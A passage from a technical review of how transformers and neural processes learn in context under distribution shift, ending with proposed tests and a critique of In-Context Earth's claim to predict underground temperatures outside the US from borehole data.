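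Methods that fit or average the measured values with fixed weights can't fail in this way, because if every measured value is ten times larger, so is the prediction. This holds for least squares, for the linear attention of Bordelon and colleagues, and for kriging with a zero-mean or constant trend once the analyst has fixed the variogram. When Naim and colleagues multiplied all the values in a context set by the same factor, the transformer's predictions grew much more slowly than the values did.

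A transformer can be far more accurate than methods such as Nadaraya–Watson regression inside its training range and far less accurate outside it. Nadaraya–Watson regression predicts with an average of the observations, weighted by their similarity to the query. At σ = 1, inside the training range, its error was 0.023, about 2,500 times the transformer's. At σ = 10, outside the range, its error was 2.75, a tenth of the transformer's.

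Shifting the inputs also reduced accuracy in these experiments, even when they did not become larger in magnitude. A transformer trained on inputs between 0 and 1 was accurate in that range but much less accurate between −1 and 0. In a harder problem, the values came from small random neural networks with ten inputs. The error was 23 per cent of the mean square value on the training distribution, 77 per cent when the range of the inputs tripled, and 79 per cent when the values were multiplied by ten.

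### Why the predictions fall short

Naim and colleagues propose two causes. The first is the normalisation step just before the output layer, which rescales the network's internal vector to a limited length. They prove that this puts a fixed ceiling on the size of any prediction. As a query moves further from the training range, the predictions level off at values that depend on the trained network.

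In-Context Earth has a different kind of ceiling. It divides its probability among 128 temperature intervals, so it cannot predict a temperature above the highest one. This may not matter if the intervals cover every temperature a borehole could plausibly reach.

The second proposed cause is that attention narrows to a few observations. If the highest attention score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, the share of the top observation among n is at least

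1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

With 40 observations, this minimum is 16 per cent for a gap of 2 and 91 per cent for a gap of 6. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of observations as one divided by the sum of the squared attention shares, which gives 40 if attention is uniform and 1 if it all goes to one observation. In the first layer, this number fell as they moved the query away from the training range, reaching about 1.8 when the query range was nine times as wide. Two points are enough in principle to determine a straight line, but the network still has to use them correctly.

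They also analysed a single attention layer without normalisation. For a very large query x, its output is approximately a·x + b, where a depends only on the trained weights and the number of observations. The measured values can affect only b, not the slope a. This is a problem for a straight line, because the model needs to learn the slope from the context set.

Naim and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the network and retraining it. The table gives the mean squared error on straight lines. The last row is the expected error from always predicting zero, calculated from the range of the coefficients.

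| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27 |
| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Two layers of attention only | under 0.005 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 39 |
| No attention or normalisation | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 42 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11 | 44 |

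Removing the final normalisation and retraining lifts the ceiling, but the error hardly improves at σ = 2 and is higher at σ = 10. The ceiling therefore does not explain the failure at moderate shifts. The evidence for the second cause is also incomplete, because Naim and colleagues measured the narrowing while shifting the query, whereas the results in this table come from scaling the coefficients. Changing the attention formula, including to linear attention, did not prevent the failure either.

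The fourth row is the hardest for their account to explain. Its model, a simple neural process of the early, averaging kind, has neither of the two proposed causes, yet it does worse than the standard transformer at every σ. A broader explanation seems more likely to me. Training rewards a network only for correct answers inside the training range, and many flexible functions agree there but differ outside it.

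Liu and colleagues point to multiplication as another difficulty. They prove that one layer of softmax attention cannot exactly square or multiply its inputs, and even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply was imprecise. They then built models from operations that can multiply exactly and trained them to perform single steps of gradient descent. When they applied one of these models repeatedly, its accuracy fell about 10,000 times less on unfamiliar problems than the transformer's did.

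Linear attention can also multiply exactly, but it failed in the experiments of Naim and colleagues, who used it in a standard transformer trained only to give correct answers. The training target probably matters as much as the design. Liu and colleagues showed their models the steps of the algorithm, and report that they have not yet managed to train a model to learn the whole algorithm from answers alone.

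The model in the fifth row of the table avoids the problem by design. Its transformer processes only the inputs, and an exact ridge regression then fits the measured values. If all the values are ten times larger, the predictions must be too. This model was about 80 times less accurate than the standard transformer at σ = 1 and about 340 times more accurate at σ = 10. It works because the designers knew which property to preserve, and it offers no such guarantee when the inputs change.

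A simpler remedy is to divide each context set's values by their scale, then multiply the prediction by the same scale. This helped far outside the training range, but it raised the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.10.

### Adjusting the attention temperature

If the problem is a step size tuned to the wrong inputs, we can try to correct it without retraining. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) does this with the attention temperature τ, which divides every attention score before the exponential. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly.

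They study a single layer with an approximation to softmax attention. When the inputs, tasks and noise each change only in overall size, and the training inputs and tasks had a variance of 1 in every direction, the best temperature is approximately

τ = a + (σ²/b + ad) / l

Here a is the variance of the new inputs, b is the variance of the new task weights, σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of input dimensions and l is the context length. As the context grows, the best temperature approaches a. This matches the one-dimensional example, where dividing the scores by τ changes the remaining error after one layer from 1 − c to 1 − c/τ, which is zero when τ equals c.

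Shorter contexts need a higher temperature. For inputs in 50 dimensions with a = 2.5, b = 1 and very little noise, the formula gives a temperature of 3.75 for a context of 100 and about 2.5 for a context of 5,000. In simulations, the adjusted model came close to the best possible linear predictor after a change in input covariance and after an increase in noise.

A single temperature cannot correct different directions by different amounts. Suppose the variance quadruples in one direction and falls to a quarter in another. Setting τ to 4 corrects the first direction exactly, but a single layer then recovers only 6 per cent of the task's coefficient in the second. The formula also requires knowing properties of the new data. An analyst can estimate *a* from the positions of the boreholes alone, but the noise and the variance of the tasks are much harder to estimate, and they matter most when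 observations are few.

Demir and Doğan also tested the language model LLaMA-2 on science questions. They put wrong but relevant answers into the prompt's examples, and a temperature estimated from the attention scores improved the model's accuracy. Adding wrong answers is a change in noise, so the result does not show that the method helps language models with new kinds of input or task.

Changing the temperature did not help the transformers of Naim and colleagues. Doubling it in a trained model left the error on straight lines almost unchanged at σ = 5 (4.2 instead of 4.3) and raised it from 27 to 30 at σ = 10. Higher temperatures were worse, and training with a modified temperature from the start did not help either. The two results are compatible because temperature corrects for the spread of the inputs, which Naim and colleagues had not changed. They had changed the size of the coefficients,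 b in the formula, which has no effect on the best temperature when there is no noise.

### Does more varied training prevent these failures?

These failures seem to conflict with the cap experiments of Goddard and colleagues, in which transformers succeeded on tasks far from any in training. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different kinds of shift. Goddard and colleagues tested task vectors with new directions but with lengths no greater than those in training. Naim and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, used larger coefficients, which make the task vector longer. Length can increase without limit, whereas a new direction can only be so far from the training directions, and a 120° cap already covers most of the sphere.

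Varying the training tasks also helps, but mainly with shifts in the property that was varied. Naim and colleagues trained on every combination of slope and intercept within their range, so their straight lines covered all directions in coefficient space, but this did not help with larger coefficients. Random rotations protected the model of Bordelon and colleagues against rotated inputs, but the formula gives no reason to expect protection against inputs with a wider overall spread.

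Widening the training range moved the failure to larger values of σ. When Naim and colleagues drew both inputs and coefficients from −5 to 5, the error on straight lines was 0.03 at σ = 5, compared with 4.3 for the original transformer. At σ = 10, twice the new range, it was 1.6, or about 4 per cent of the mean square value. The original transformer's error was about 2 per cent at twice its own range, so the wider training doesn't seem to have improved the model's ability to go beyond the range it was trained on.

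Widening the training range also made the model less accurate on the original distribution (σ = 1), where the error rose from 0.000009 to 0.01, and to 0.13 with a range of −10 to 10. This loss comes from the network's approximation, because an exact Bayesian predictor would lose no accuracy from the wider prior when noiseless points determine the line. With a range of −100 to 100, the same training procedure failed even inside the range.

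In another test, by Naim and colleagues, a transformer only partly combined the tasks it had learned, contrary to more optimistic results. It was trained on constant functions and on lines through the origin, but never on lines with both an intercept and a slope. On such lines its error was 0.11, about a quarter of the mean square value, even with coefficients the same size as in training. Kwon and colleagues proved that linear attention can combine tasks from separate subspaces if the contexts are long enough, but this transformer used softmax attention and saw at most 41 points. Training on several fixed mixtures of intercept and slope reduced the error to 0.01, still about a thousand times the error after ordinary training.

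In-Context Earth's training has some of the right kinds of variety. The random rotation about the vertical axis should protect the model against changes in the boreholes' horizontal layout, much as rotated covariances did in the linear model. Its training neighbourhoods probably also differ in size, because forty neighbouring boreholes cover a much smaller area in a dense oil field than in a region with little drilling. But the training procedure doesn't vary the relation between temperature and depth beyond what the American data contain, so the model is more likely to fail in a region with much steeper temperature gradients.

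## Which tests separate a transferable prior from memory and from interpolation?

Suppose a network trained on American boreholes uses local readings to predict underground temperatures well in another country. It may be using memorized patterns from training regions that resemble the new one. It may be interpolating between the local readings, in which case kriging or another local method could match its predictions. Or it may have a transferable prior, meaning a learned prior that local readings can correct on tasks outside the training range, and that makes predictions better than those based on the readings alone.

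A transferable prior, memory and interpolation can all produce a low average error, so we need tests on which their results would differ. The table gives the expected results for a network that uses only one of the three, though a real network may well combine them.

| Test | Recall | Generic interpolator | Transferable prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | As accurate as before | No basis for a prediction | Average of the training regions, with wide uncertainty |
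| Growing context | Error stays level or soon stops falling | Error starts high and keeps falling | Error starts lower, and the advantage shrinks |
| Shuffled values | No change | Close to the average reading | Less accurate and less certain |
| Context from another region | Fits the query's own region | Fits the other region | Fits the other region |
| All readings raised by 10 °C | Moves 0 °C, or jumps | Moves 10 °C | Moves 5 °C with one reading, 9.5 °C with twenty |
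| Random split or split by site | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Split by spatial block | Accurate only near training blocks | Little change | Small loss |
| Split by whole region | Accurate only if a training region is similar | Little change | Small loss |
| Against refitted kriging | Depends on similarity to training regions | About equal | Better, mainly with few readings |
| Against inverse-distance weighting or copying | Depends on similarity to training regions | Equal or better | Better |
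| All positions moved together | Prediction changes | No change | No change |
| Similar training regions removed | Large loss | Little change | Small loss |
| Probes and interventions | A stored region drives the prediction | Readings and distances drive it | An estimate of the new region's properties drives it |
| Calibration in the new region | Overconfident | Depends on the fitted variogram | Good, unless the region is extreme |

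A network that relies on recall might predict from position alone, or it might use the readings to recognise the most similar training region, as exact updating does with the 20-or-30 prior. This second kind of recall is harder to detect because the predictions still respond to the context set.

### Removing, adding and shuffling readings

The easiest tests to run change only the context set. Removing every reading shows what the network predicts without local evidence, but this test is informative only if the network was trained on very small context sets. In-Context Earth always had twenty readings in training, so an empty context set would be an unfamiliar input and the output would mean little.

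Adding readings one at a time shows how quickly the error falls. The earlier prior on temperature gradients has a mean of 25 °C/km, and the prior and the noise each have a standard deviation of 5 °C/km. Over regions drawn from that prior, a plain average of n readings has an expected squared error of 25/n, while the posterior mean has 25/(n + 1). Using the prior therefore halves the error after one reading but reduces it by only 5 per cent after twenty.

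In a particular region whose gradient differs from 25 by D, the posterior mean beats the plain average only if

D² < σ²(2 + 1/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The limit on D is 8.7 °C/km after one reading and 7.2 after twenty. The prior thus helps in a region with a gradient of 31 and hurts in one with a gradient of 45, where the expected squared error after one reading is 106 instead of 25. More readings would correct the estimate in the hotter region, but the prior is not a transferable one there because the readings alone do better.

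Shuffling the temperatures among the boreholes keeps their mean and spread but breaks the link between place and value. If an interpolator's weights add up to one, its average prediction over all possible shuffles is the mean of the readings. In the earlier example with three boreholes, kriging's prediction would go from 45.1 °C to an average of 46.7 °C. A network that has learned that rock gets hotter with depth should also make less certain predictions, because some shallow readings are now hotter than deep ones. However, few real regions look like a shuffled one, so the network may do badly simply because the input is unusual. Shuffling only readings from similar depths is a milder test.

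We could also ask about a point in Kansas and supply readings from Nevada. A network that uses its context set should predict a Nevada temperature, whether it interpolates or has a prior, so this test detects only recall. The test also requires something in the input that identifies Kansas, and In-Context Earth gets little beyond ground elevation.

### Raising every reading by 10 degrees

A more informative test adds the same amount to every reading. Suppose the readings and the query are all at one depth, and the prior and noise have equal variance. The normal update gives the mean of n readings a weight of n/(n + 1), so raising every reading by 10 °C raises the prediction by 10n/(n + 1) °C.

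| Predictor | 1 reading | 4 readings | 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by position | 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| Interpolator with weights adding to one | 10 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| Prior with the same standard deviation as the noise | 5 °C | 8 °C | 9.5 °C |
| Prior with a fifth of that standard deviation | 0.4 °C | 1.4 °C | 4.4 °C |
| Equal mix of a remembered value and the local average | 5 °C | 5 °C | 5 °C |

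With twenty readings, the wider prior is only half a degree away from pure interpolation, and the network's ordinary errors could easily hide that difference. Such a prior is much easier to see in short contexts. We also need to test more than one context size, because with a single reading the wider prior looks the same as the equal mix in the last row.

The test also needs shifts of several sizes. Suppose a network has learned only two kinds of region, at 40 °C and 50 °C, and is given twenty readings that average 40 °C, with noise of 5 °C. Under exact updating, raising the readings by 4 °C moves the prediction by less than 0.01 °C. Raising them by 6 °C or 20 °C moves it by almost 10 °C. If the test used only a 10 °C shift, this network would look exactly like an interpolator.

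A response below 10 °C can occur without a prior, because Naim and colleagues found that transformers' predictions grow too slowly once the values leave the training range. The shifted readings should therefore stay at temperatures that were common in training. A network that responds by the full 10 °C might still have a prior, with no preference for a region's average temperature but a strong one for how temperature rises with depth. To test for a prior on this gradient, we could raise each reading by 10 °C per kilometre of its depth and query a deeper point. If the readings lie between 1 and 2 km and the query is at 3 km, the prediction from a weighted average rises by 10 to 20 °C, and the prediction from kriging with a fitted depth trend rises by 30 °C. The prediction of a network with a prior on the gradient should rise by less than 30 °C, and the rise should get closer to 30 °C as readings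 are added.

### Splitting the data

Another way to detect memory is to hold out some of the data from training. Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby values to resemble one another, makes this difficult. After a random split, almost every test point has a training point close by, so a model can score well by remembering local values.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large this effect can be. They used measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts forest biomass from satellite and environmental data. R², the share of the variation the model explains, was 0.53 with a random split but 0.14 when they held out whole clusters of sites. When they instead removed all training data within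 a set distance of each test point, R² was about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

A second random forest that received only the coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. This control for recall is useful because it shows how much accuracy comes from being near the training data. The common check for a spatial pattern in the errors would have missed the problem, because the errors from the random split showed none.

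Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject spatial splits as the remedy. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, repeatedly sampled 500 cells from it, and compared each method's estimated error with the real error over the whole map. Random splits gave nearly unbiased estimates when the samples were spread over the area, but underestimated the error when the samples were clustered. Spatial splits overestimated the error. They recommend scoring a map on a separate random sample from the mapped area.

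Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over an area that the samples cover, where many points have training data nearby. A network applied on another continent has none nearby, so a random split doesn't measure its error there. Their recommendation still applies within the new region, but for boreholes it would mean drilling at random locations.

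Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) point out in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that holding out a spatial block can also remove a whole range of conditions from the training data. If the only hot province is in the test set, the model is tested on a new place and a new kind of task at once. They warn that this overstates the error of ordinary interpolation, but recommend it when extrapolation is the goal. A transfer study would ideally hold out some regions that resemble the training data and some that don't, and report the results separately.

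### Leakage through the context set

In-context models need extra care because test data can reach them through the weights or through the context set. If a borehole is held out as a test target but stays in the context sets of neighbouring training examples, its temperature still influences the weights. It has to be removed from the training context sets as well as the training targets.

The model can legitimately use readings from the new region at prediction time, but a reading from the query's own borehole, 50 metres higher up, would almost determine the answer. Holding out the whole region does not prevent this, because it only separates the test data from the training data. The solution is to split the region's data by site, so that all readings from one borehole are either in the context set or among the queries.

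Even when a test uses different boreholes, the distance between query and context should match the intended use. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave‐One‐Out Cross‐Validation for map validation*, choose which points to leave out so that the distances from test points to training points resemble those expected when the model is used. In their simulations, this gave reliable error estimates for both interpolation and prediction in new areas, whereas leaving out single points or fixed buffers did so only in some cases.

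*kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to large datasets by leaving out groups of points. It tries many groupings and keeps the one whose test distances best match the distances from the points of interest to their nearest observations. The mismatch is the average difference between the two sorted lists of distances. Suppose the points of interest lie 5, 10 and 30 km from their nearest observations. A random split with test distances of 1, 2 and 3 km has a mismatch of 13 km, and a grouping with test distances of 6, 12 and 24 km reduces it to 3 km. In the paper's simulations, error estimates tended to be more accurate when the mismatch was smaller.

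For an in-context model, we can apply the same matching to the distances between queries and context readings. If engineers want temperatures 20 km from the nearest borehole, a test with readings 500 metres away is much too easy. Matching distances does not make the geology match, so we still need to hold out regions.

### Comparing with local methods

A network that does well on a held-out region may still be a generic interpolator. We can test this by giving the same readings to a local method and comparing the errors.

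The simplest interpolation baseline is inverse-distance weighting, which averages the readings with weights proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance to the query. In the three-borehole example, every hole is 10 km away, so each gets a third of the weight and the prediction is 46.7 °C. The method requires no variogram, but it doesn't account for redundancy among the readings or any trend with depth, so beating it is weak evidence of a transferable prior.

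The baseline should also have the same information as the network. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, predicted forest biomass in Guaviare, Colombia, from nearby measurements and satellite data. Their neural process had an R² of 0.75. Inverse-distance weighting, which had no satellite data, had an R² of −0.23, worse than always predicting the average. A method based on decision trees, with the satellite data but no context set, scored 0.74, so conditioning on nearby measurements may have added very little accuracy.

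Kriging is a much stronger baseline. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (Castruccio, 2026) ran 25 old and new methods on 29 leaderboards from past competitions. Kriging or a closely related Gaussian process was the best of these methods on 20 leaderboards and came within 3.7 per cent of the original winner on all 29.

The methods differed mainly at points far from any observation. One of the competitions used a satellite map of land temperature with gaps left by clouds. Within three grid cells of an observation, between four and seven of Castruccio's entries had errors within 5 per cent of the best. Deep inside the gaps, no other entry came within 5 per cent of the best. If the queries in a transfer test lie close to their context readings, the network and kriging will probably have similar errors, whatever the network has learned.

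The test also needs enough data to detect a difference. The best new method on that map had an error 8.7 per cent below that of the best published entry, but chance could explain even this difference. Comparing two methods on the same points is much more precise than comparing published averages. Testing a claim about new regions also requires several regions, because a thousand queries in one basin are only one example of transfer.

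How we interpret a network's win over kriging depends on where the variogram comes from. If we refit the variogram to the same twenty readings that the network receives, kriging uses no data from other regions, so a network that beats it has gained something from its training. That gain may only be a better variogram, since twenty readings are too few to fit one well. We can check for this by comparing the network with kriging that uses a variogram pooled from the training regions. A third comparison, with the variogram refitted to all the other boreholes in the new region, shows whether the network is still worth using where local data are plentiful.

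In a trial on daily rainfall over the Alps, Castruccio found that generative models trained on other regions predicted less accurately than kriging fitted only to each day's observations. The generative models' predictive distributions were modestly better than kriging's, so a transfer study should score the whole distribution as well as the best guess.

### Copying from the context

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) uses an even simpler baseline for forecasting. The baseline takes the last few values of a recording, finds the earlier stretch that matches them most closely, and copies what came next. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, it finds the previous 1, 2 and forecasts 3, 2, 1, 2.

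Copying was more accurate than six pretrained forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems, with 512 values of context. It needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, the best of the transformers. Copying also did well on data from electronic circuits and heart recordings, but two of the pretrained models had a lower mean absolute error (the average size of the error) on a simulated turbulent flow.

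Copying improves with longer contexts too. Zhang and Gilpin derive that its error should fall in proportion to

L^(−1/d)

where L is the context length and d is the dimension of the system's long-run motion. If d is 2, a context four times as long halves the error. An error that falls steadily as the context grows is therefore no evidence of a learned prior, or even of anything more sophisticated than copying.

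Chronos did beat copying on short contexts, which are again the most informative. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues the local trend, which works well when the recording is too short to contain a close match. For boreholes, the equivalent baseline copies the temperature of the reading closest to the query in position and depth.

A network that performs worse than copying uses its context poorly, but it is not necessarily copying, because an imprecise version of the transition-counting rule from Bao and colleagues could also perform worse.

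### Moving coordinates and removing training regions

If a network has memorised temperatures by position, shifting all the boreholes and the query by the same amount should change its prediction. The shift should not change the prediction of an interpolator that uses only distances, or of a prior that isn't tied to particular places. In-Context Earth already centres its coordinates, so it would pass this test automatically. Raising every elevation by a kilometre would be more informative but harder to interpret, because high ground is usually cooler and a good prior could include that.

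A more direct test of recall is to remove the training regions that most resemble the new one and retrain the network. If accuracy in the new region drops sharply, the network was probably relying on those regions. Some loss is likely from having less data, so a second network should be trained with the same number of randomly chosen regions removed. The test is limited by the difficulty of identifying similar regions. Selecting them by average temperature gradient, for example, might leave in a region with similar groundwater flow, which the network could still use.

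### Probes and interventions

The tests so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that is trained on the network's internal vectors to predict, for example, the new region's temperature gradient or which training region is most similar to it.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The gradient is easy to calculate from the readings, so a probe might recover it even from an untrained network with random weights. Running the probe on such a network is therefore an essential control.

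Separating a prior from an interpolator is even harder. With a fixed number of readings, the posterior mean μ + w(ȳ − μ) is a rescaled and shifted version of the average reading ȳ, so a linear probe that can decode one can decode the other equally well. Telling them apart requires context sets of several sizes, so that w varies and no single linear function relates the two.

In an intervention, we change one of the network's internal vectors and measure the effect on its predictions. Suppose a probe has found a direction that represents the temperature gradient. If the network uses this estimate of the gradient, shifting the vector along that direction by the equivalent of 5 °C/km should raise its predictions by about 10 °C at a depth of 2 km and 20 °C at 4 km. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

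Two control models can help interpret the result. One copy of the network could train with absolute coordinates and scrambled context values, which forces it to rely on recall. Another could train on random Gaussian fields that share the American variogram, so that it can learn to interpolate but learns nothing else about American geology. If the real network responds to interventions as the Gaussian copy does, its prior may contain little more than a variogram.

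The link that Bao and colleagues found between attention patterns and a system's dimension is probing evidence. However, more complicated inputs might affect attention this way in any transformer, trained or not. The evidence would be stronger if altering the attention pattern changed the forecasts as expected. Even that would only show how the network reaches its predictions, which could still be worse than kriging's.

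### Calibration in the new region

A useful prior should also give well-calibrated uncertainty. Young and Keshav test this by dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation. If the model is well calibrated, the results have a standard deviation of 1. They also calculate the percentage of true values that fall within one, two and three of the model's standard deviations from its prediction. For a normal distribution, these should be 68.3, 95.4 and 99.7 per cent.

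In Guaviare, Young and Keshav's neural process had a nearly ideal standard deviation of 0.997, but its coverage was 79.1, 94.1 and 98.0 per cent. The narrowest range was too wide and the widest was too narrow, and neither error is visible in the standard deviation. They trained a separate model for each region, so these results do not show whether calibration transfers.

Averaging over regions can hide errors in the same way. If the one-standard-deviation range contains 95 per cent of the true values in one region and 41 per cent in another, the average is 68 per cent, which is about what good calibration would give. A network can also be well calibrated without making useful predictions, if it predicts a suitably wide range everywhere. The log score used in training is a better overall measure because it rewards narrow distributions that contain the true value.

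### A combination that would be enough

No single test here can establish a transferable prior, but four together could. Researchers would first hold out several whole regions, including some with temperature gradients outside the training range. They would also remove each query's own borehole from its context set and ensure that the query's distances to the remaining boreholes match those in real use.

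A test for interpolation would compare the network with kriging on the same readings, using context sets of one to twenty readings and running kriging with both a refitted and a pooled variogram. A network trained only on sets of twenty would first need retraining on sets of varied sizes. If the network beats both versions of kriging across several regions, and by the widest margin when readings are few, generic interpolation is an unlikely explanation.

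Next, they would retrain without the most similar training regions. If most of the advantage over kriging remains, recall is also unlikely. Finally, they would raise the readings by several amounts at each context size. The response should grow with the number of readings, roughly as n/(n + r) for some fixed r, which would show that the readings are correcting the prior. They would also have to check calibration in each region separately before anyone relies on the stated uncertainty. Probes and interventions could explain how the network does this, but an engineer choosing where to drill would not need them.

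## Did a model trained on US boreholes transfer to other continents?

O'Malley and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained their model, In-Context Earth, only on boreholes in the contiguous United States. With twenty local readings for each prediction and no change to its weights, the model predicted underground temperatures in Alberta, Australia and the United Kingdom with mean absolute errors of 2.2, 6.2 and 5.4 °C, respectively. They conclude that it is "not memorizing regional patterns" and has learned a prior for heat transport, which local readings can update.

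The results show that the model works in places it never saw in training. They are weaker evidence about the prior, because the kriging baseline probably used its US settings on other continents and some context sets may have included readings from the target's own well.

### How the model represents a borehole

O'Malley and colleagues draw the twenty readings from the forty nearest and, by their description, turn each one into 194 numbers. One is the depth, one is the ground elevation, 128 mark the reading's temperature interval, and 64 give its horizontal position.

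Position takes so many numbers because the raw coordinates of two boreholes a few hundred metres apart are almost identical. The model instead receives sines and cosines of the latitude and longitude at sixteen frequencies:

sin(2ⁱπ·lat), cos(2ⁱπ·lat), sin(2ⁱπ·lon), cos(2ⁱπ·lon), for i = 0, 1, …, 15

The slow waves capture the broad layout, and the fastest, at 32,768 times the lowest frequency, separate close neighbours.

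The team centres and rotates each group of boreholes before this step, so clusters with the same layout in Kansas and Queensland can have identical position codes. This prevents the network from memorising temperatures by location, but it could still learn that a certain pattern of elevations, depths and temperatures usually comes from a certain American basin.

The centring appears to work in degrees, which distorts distances. A degree of longitude is 66 per cent as long as a degree of latitude at 49° N, the northern edge of most of the training data, but only 57 per cent at 55° N, in the middle of Alberta. Layouts in Alberta and the UK are therefore stretched more than almost any in training. This shift in the inputs is mild, and the low errors there suggest that it does little harm to the model's predictions.

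The temperature code could cause more trouble. Each interval has its own input, so the code doesn't encode the fact that one interval is slightly hotter than the next. The network has to learn this from examples, and very hot readings are rare in the training data.

### Errors with one to forty readings

O'Malley and colleagues also varied the size of the context set. The table gives the mean absolute error in °C, with their kriging baseline in the last row.

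| Method and number of readings | US | Alberta | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Context Earth, 1 | 6.15 | 3.65 | 7.50 | 6.86 |
| In-Context Earth, 2 | 5.46 | 2.85 | 6.72 | 6.26 |
| In-Context Earth, 5 | 4.96 | 2.50 | 6.32 | 5.73 |
| In-Context Earth, 10 | 4.84 | 2.34 | 6.21 | 5.94 |
| In-Context Earth, 20 | 4.75 | 2.22 | 6.17 | 5.39 |
| In-Context Earth, 40 | 4.73 | 2.19 | 6.21 | 5.34 |
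| Universal kriging, 20 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 28.5 | 8.9 |

The model needs few readings. Going from one reading to twenty lowers the error by 39 per cent in Alberta but only by 18 to 23 per cent elsewhere, and in every region at least three quarters of that improvement comes by the fifth reading. Readings beyond twenty hardly help, so the remaining error must come mostly from measurement noise and variation too fine for the boreholes to capture (together, the nugget in a variogram), or from mistakes that more readings do not correct.

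A good prior would produce this pattern of low error from the first reading and quickly diminishing gains. But a much simpler method also needs only one reading. It takes the nearest temperature and adds a fixed number of degrees per kilometre of extra depth. O'Malley and colleagues do not report that baseline, which might do nearly as well if the nearest reading is close by and at a similar depth.

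The UK error rises from 5.73 to 5.94 °C between five and ten readings before falling again. The team probably trained a separate network for each row, since the setting for the number of readings applies to training as well as testing. If so, the rise roughly indicates how much results vary between training runs, and the table does not show how one learned prior responds as readings accumulate.

### Why kriging failed in Australia

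Kriging's error in Australia is the most surprising number in the table. With twenty readings it is 28.5 °C, almost four times In-Context Earth's error with one reading. In the US, the two methods' errors differ by only 0.4 °C.

For kriging, O'Malley and colleagues first fit a straight line, T = a + bz, to temperature against depth z and subtract it from the readings. They then predict the residual at the query by kriging the twenty nearest residuals, using one exponential variogram fitted to 300,000 pairs of training points. Finally, they add the line back. When they choose the nearest readings, a kilometre of depth counts as much as forty kilometres of horizontal distance.

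They report fitting both the line and the variogram to the training data and mention no refitting abroad, so kriging in Australia probably used an American temperature gradient and an American variogram. They also tried a trend that varied with latitude and longitude, but it performed very poorly outside the US. That suggests they didn't refit it either, because a trend extrapolated from American coordinates would fail that badly, while one refitted in Australia would have no obvious reason to.

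A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the American line starts at 15 °C at the surface and rises by 30 °C per kilometre of depth, while the true temperature in a hot Australian basin starts at the same value and rises by 45 °C per kilometre. The query is at 2 km, where the rock is at 105 °C. All the readings come from 1.5 km, where the rock is at 82.5 °C. The American line gives 60 °C at that depth, so each reading is 22.5 °C above the line.

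| Version of kriging | Prediction at 2 km | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient known | 105 °C | 0 °C |
| American line, weights on the departures add up to one | 97.5 °C | 7.5 °C |
| American line, readings too far away to get any weight | 75 °C | 30 °C |

The last row describes what can happen if the weights do not have to add up to one. An American variogram may have a short range, and when the Australian boreholes lie beyond that range, the prediction falls back to the American line. Textbook universal kriging avoids this because it re-estimates the trend from the local readings for every query. O'Malley and colleagues call their baseline universal kriging but describe subtracting a trend fitted beforehand. An average error of 28.5 °C seems too large for a method that uses nearby readings well, so such a fallback is a plausible explanation.

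O'Malley and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting underground temperatures in Australia to its geology. They describe hot basement rock, rich in radioactive elements, beneath the stacked sedimentary basins of the Cooper–Eromanga system, and argue that the resulting temperatures do not vary smoothly with depth or location. This would make kriging less accurate, because it assumes that one variogram applies everywhere. Sparse drilling may add to the problem. Australia is nearly as large as the contiguous US, but Holgate and Gerner (2010), in *OZTemp Well Temperature Data*, list only 17,247 records from 5,513 wells, compared with about 400,000 American measurements. A learned prior should help more where readings are further apart.

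Neither explanation fits Alberta, where kriging's error is four times the model's. The province's geologists have made smooth temperature maps from its boreholes for decades. For *Temperature distributions at the Paleozoic and Precambrian surfaces*, Jones, Lam and Majorowicz (1985) already had 28,260 wells, or about one per 23 km². The American dataset has a similar density, about one measurement per 20 km². If kriging works well in the US at that density, it should also work in Alberta when fitted to Albertan data.

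The Alberta Geological Survey has built its own temperature model of the province by kriging and publishes the predictions at intervals of 4 km horizontally and 125 m in depth. Testing that method on the same held-out readings would be a much fairer comparison than applying an American trend.

If the baseline used American settings, the comparison shows that In-Context Earth adapts to foreign temperature gradients better than a kriging model fixed in advance. But generic interpolation with a local depth trend might do as well, and testing that would require a comparison with kriging refitted to the local readings.

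### How strong is the American result?

The comparison with kriging in the US is fairer, because kriging's trend and variogram come from the test region. In-Context Earth's error there is about 7 per cent lower than kriging's. Its reported errors are also lower than those of two other US temperature models, but those figures are not directly comparable.

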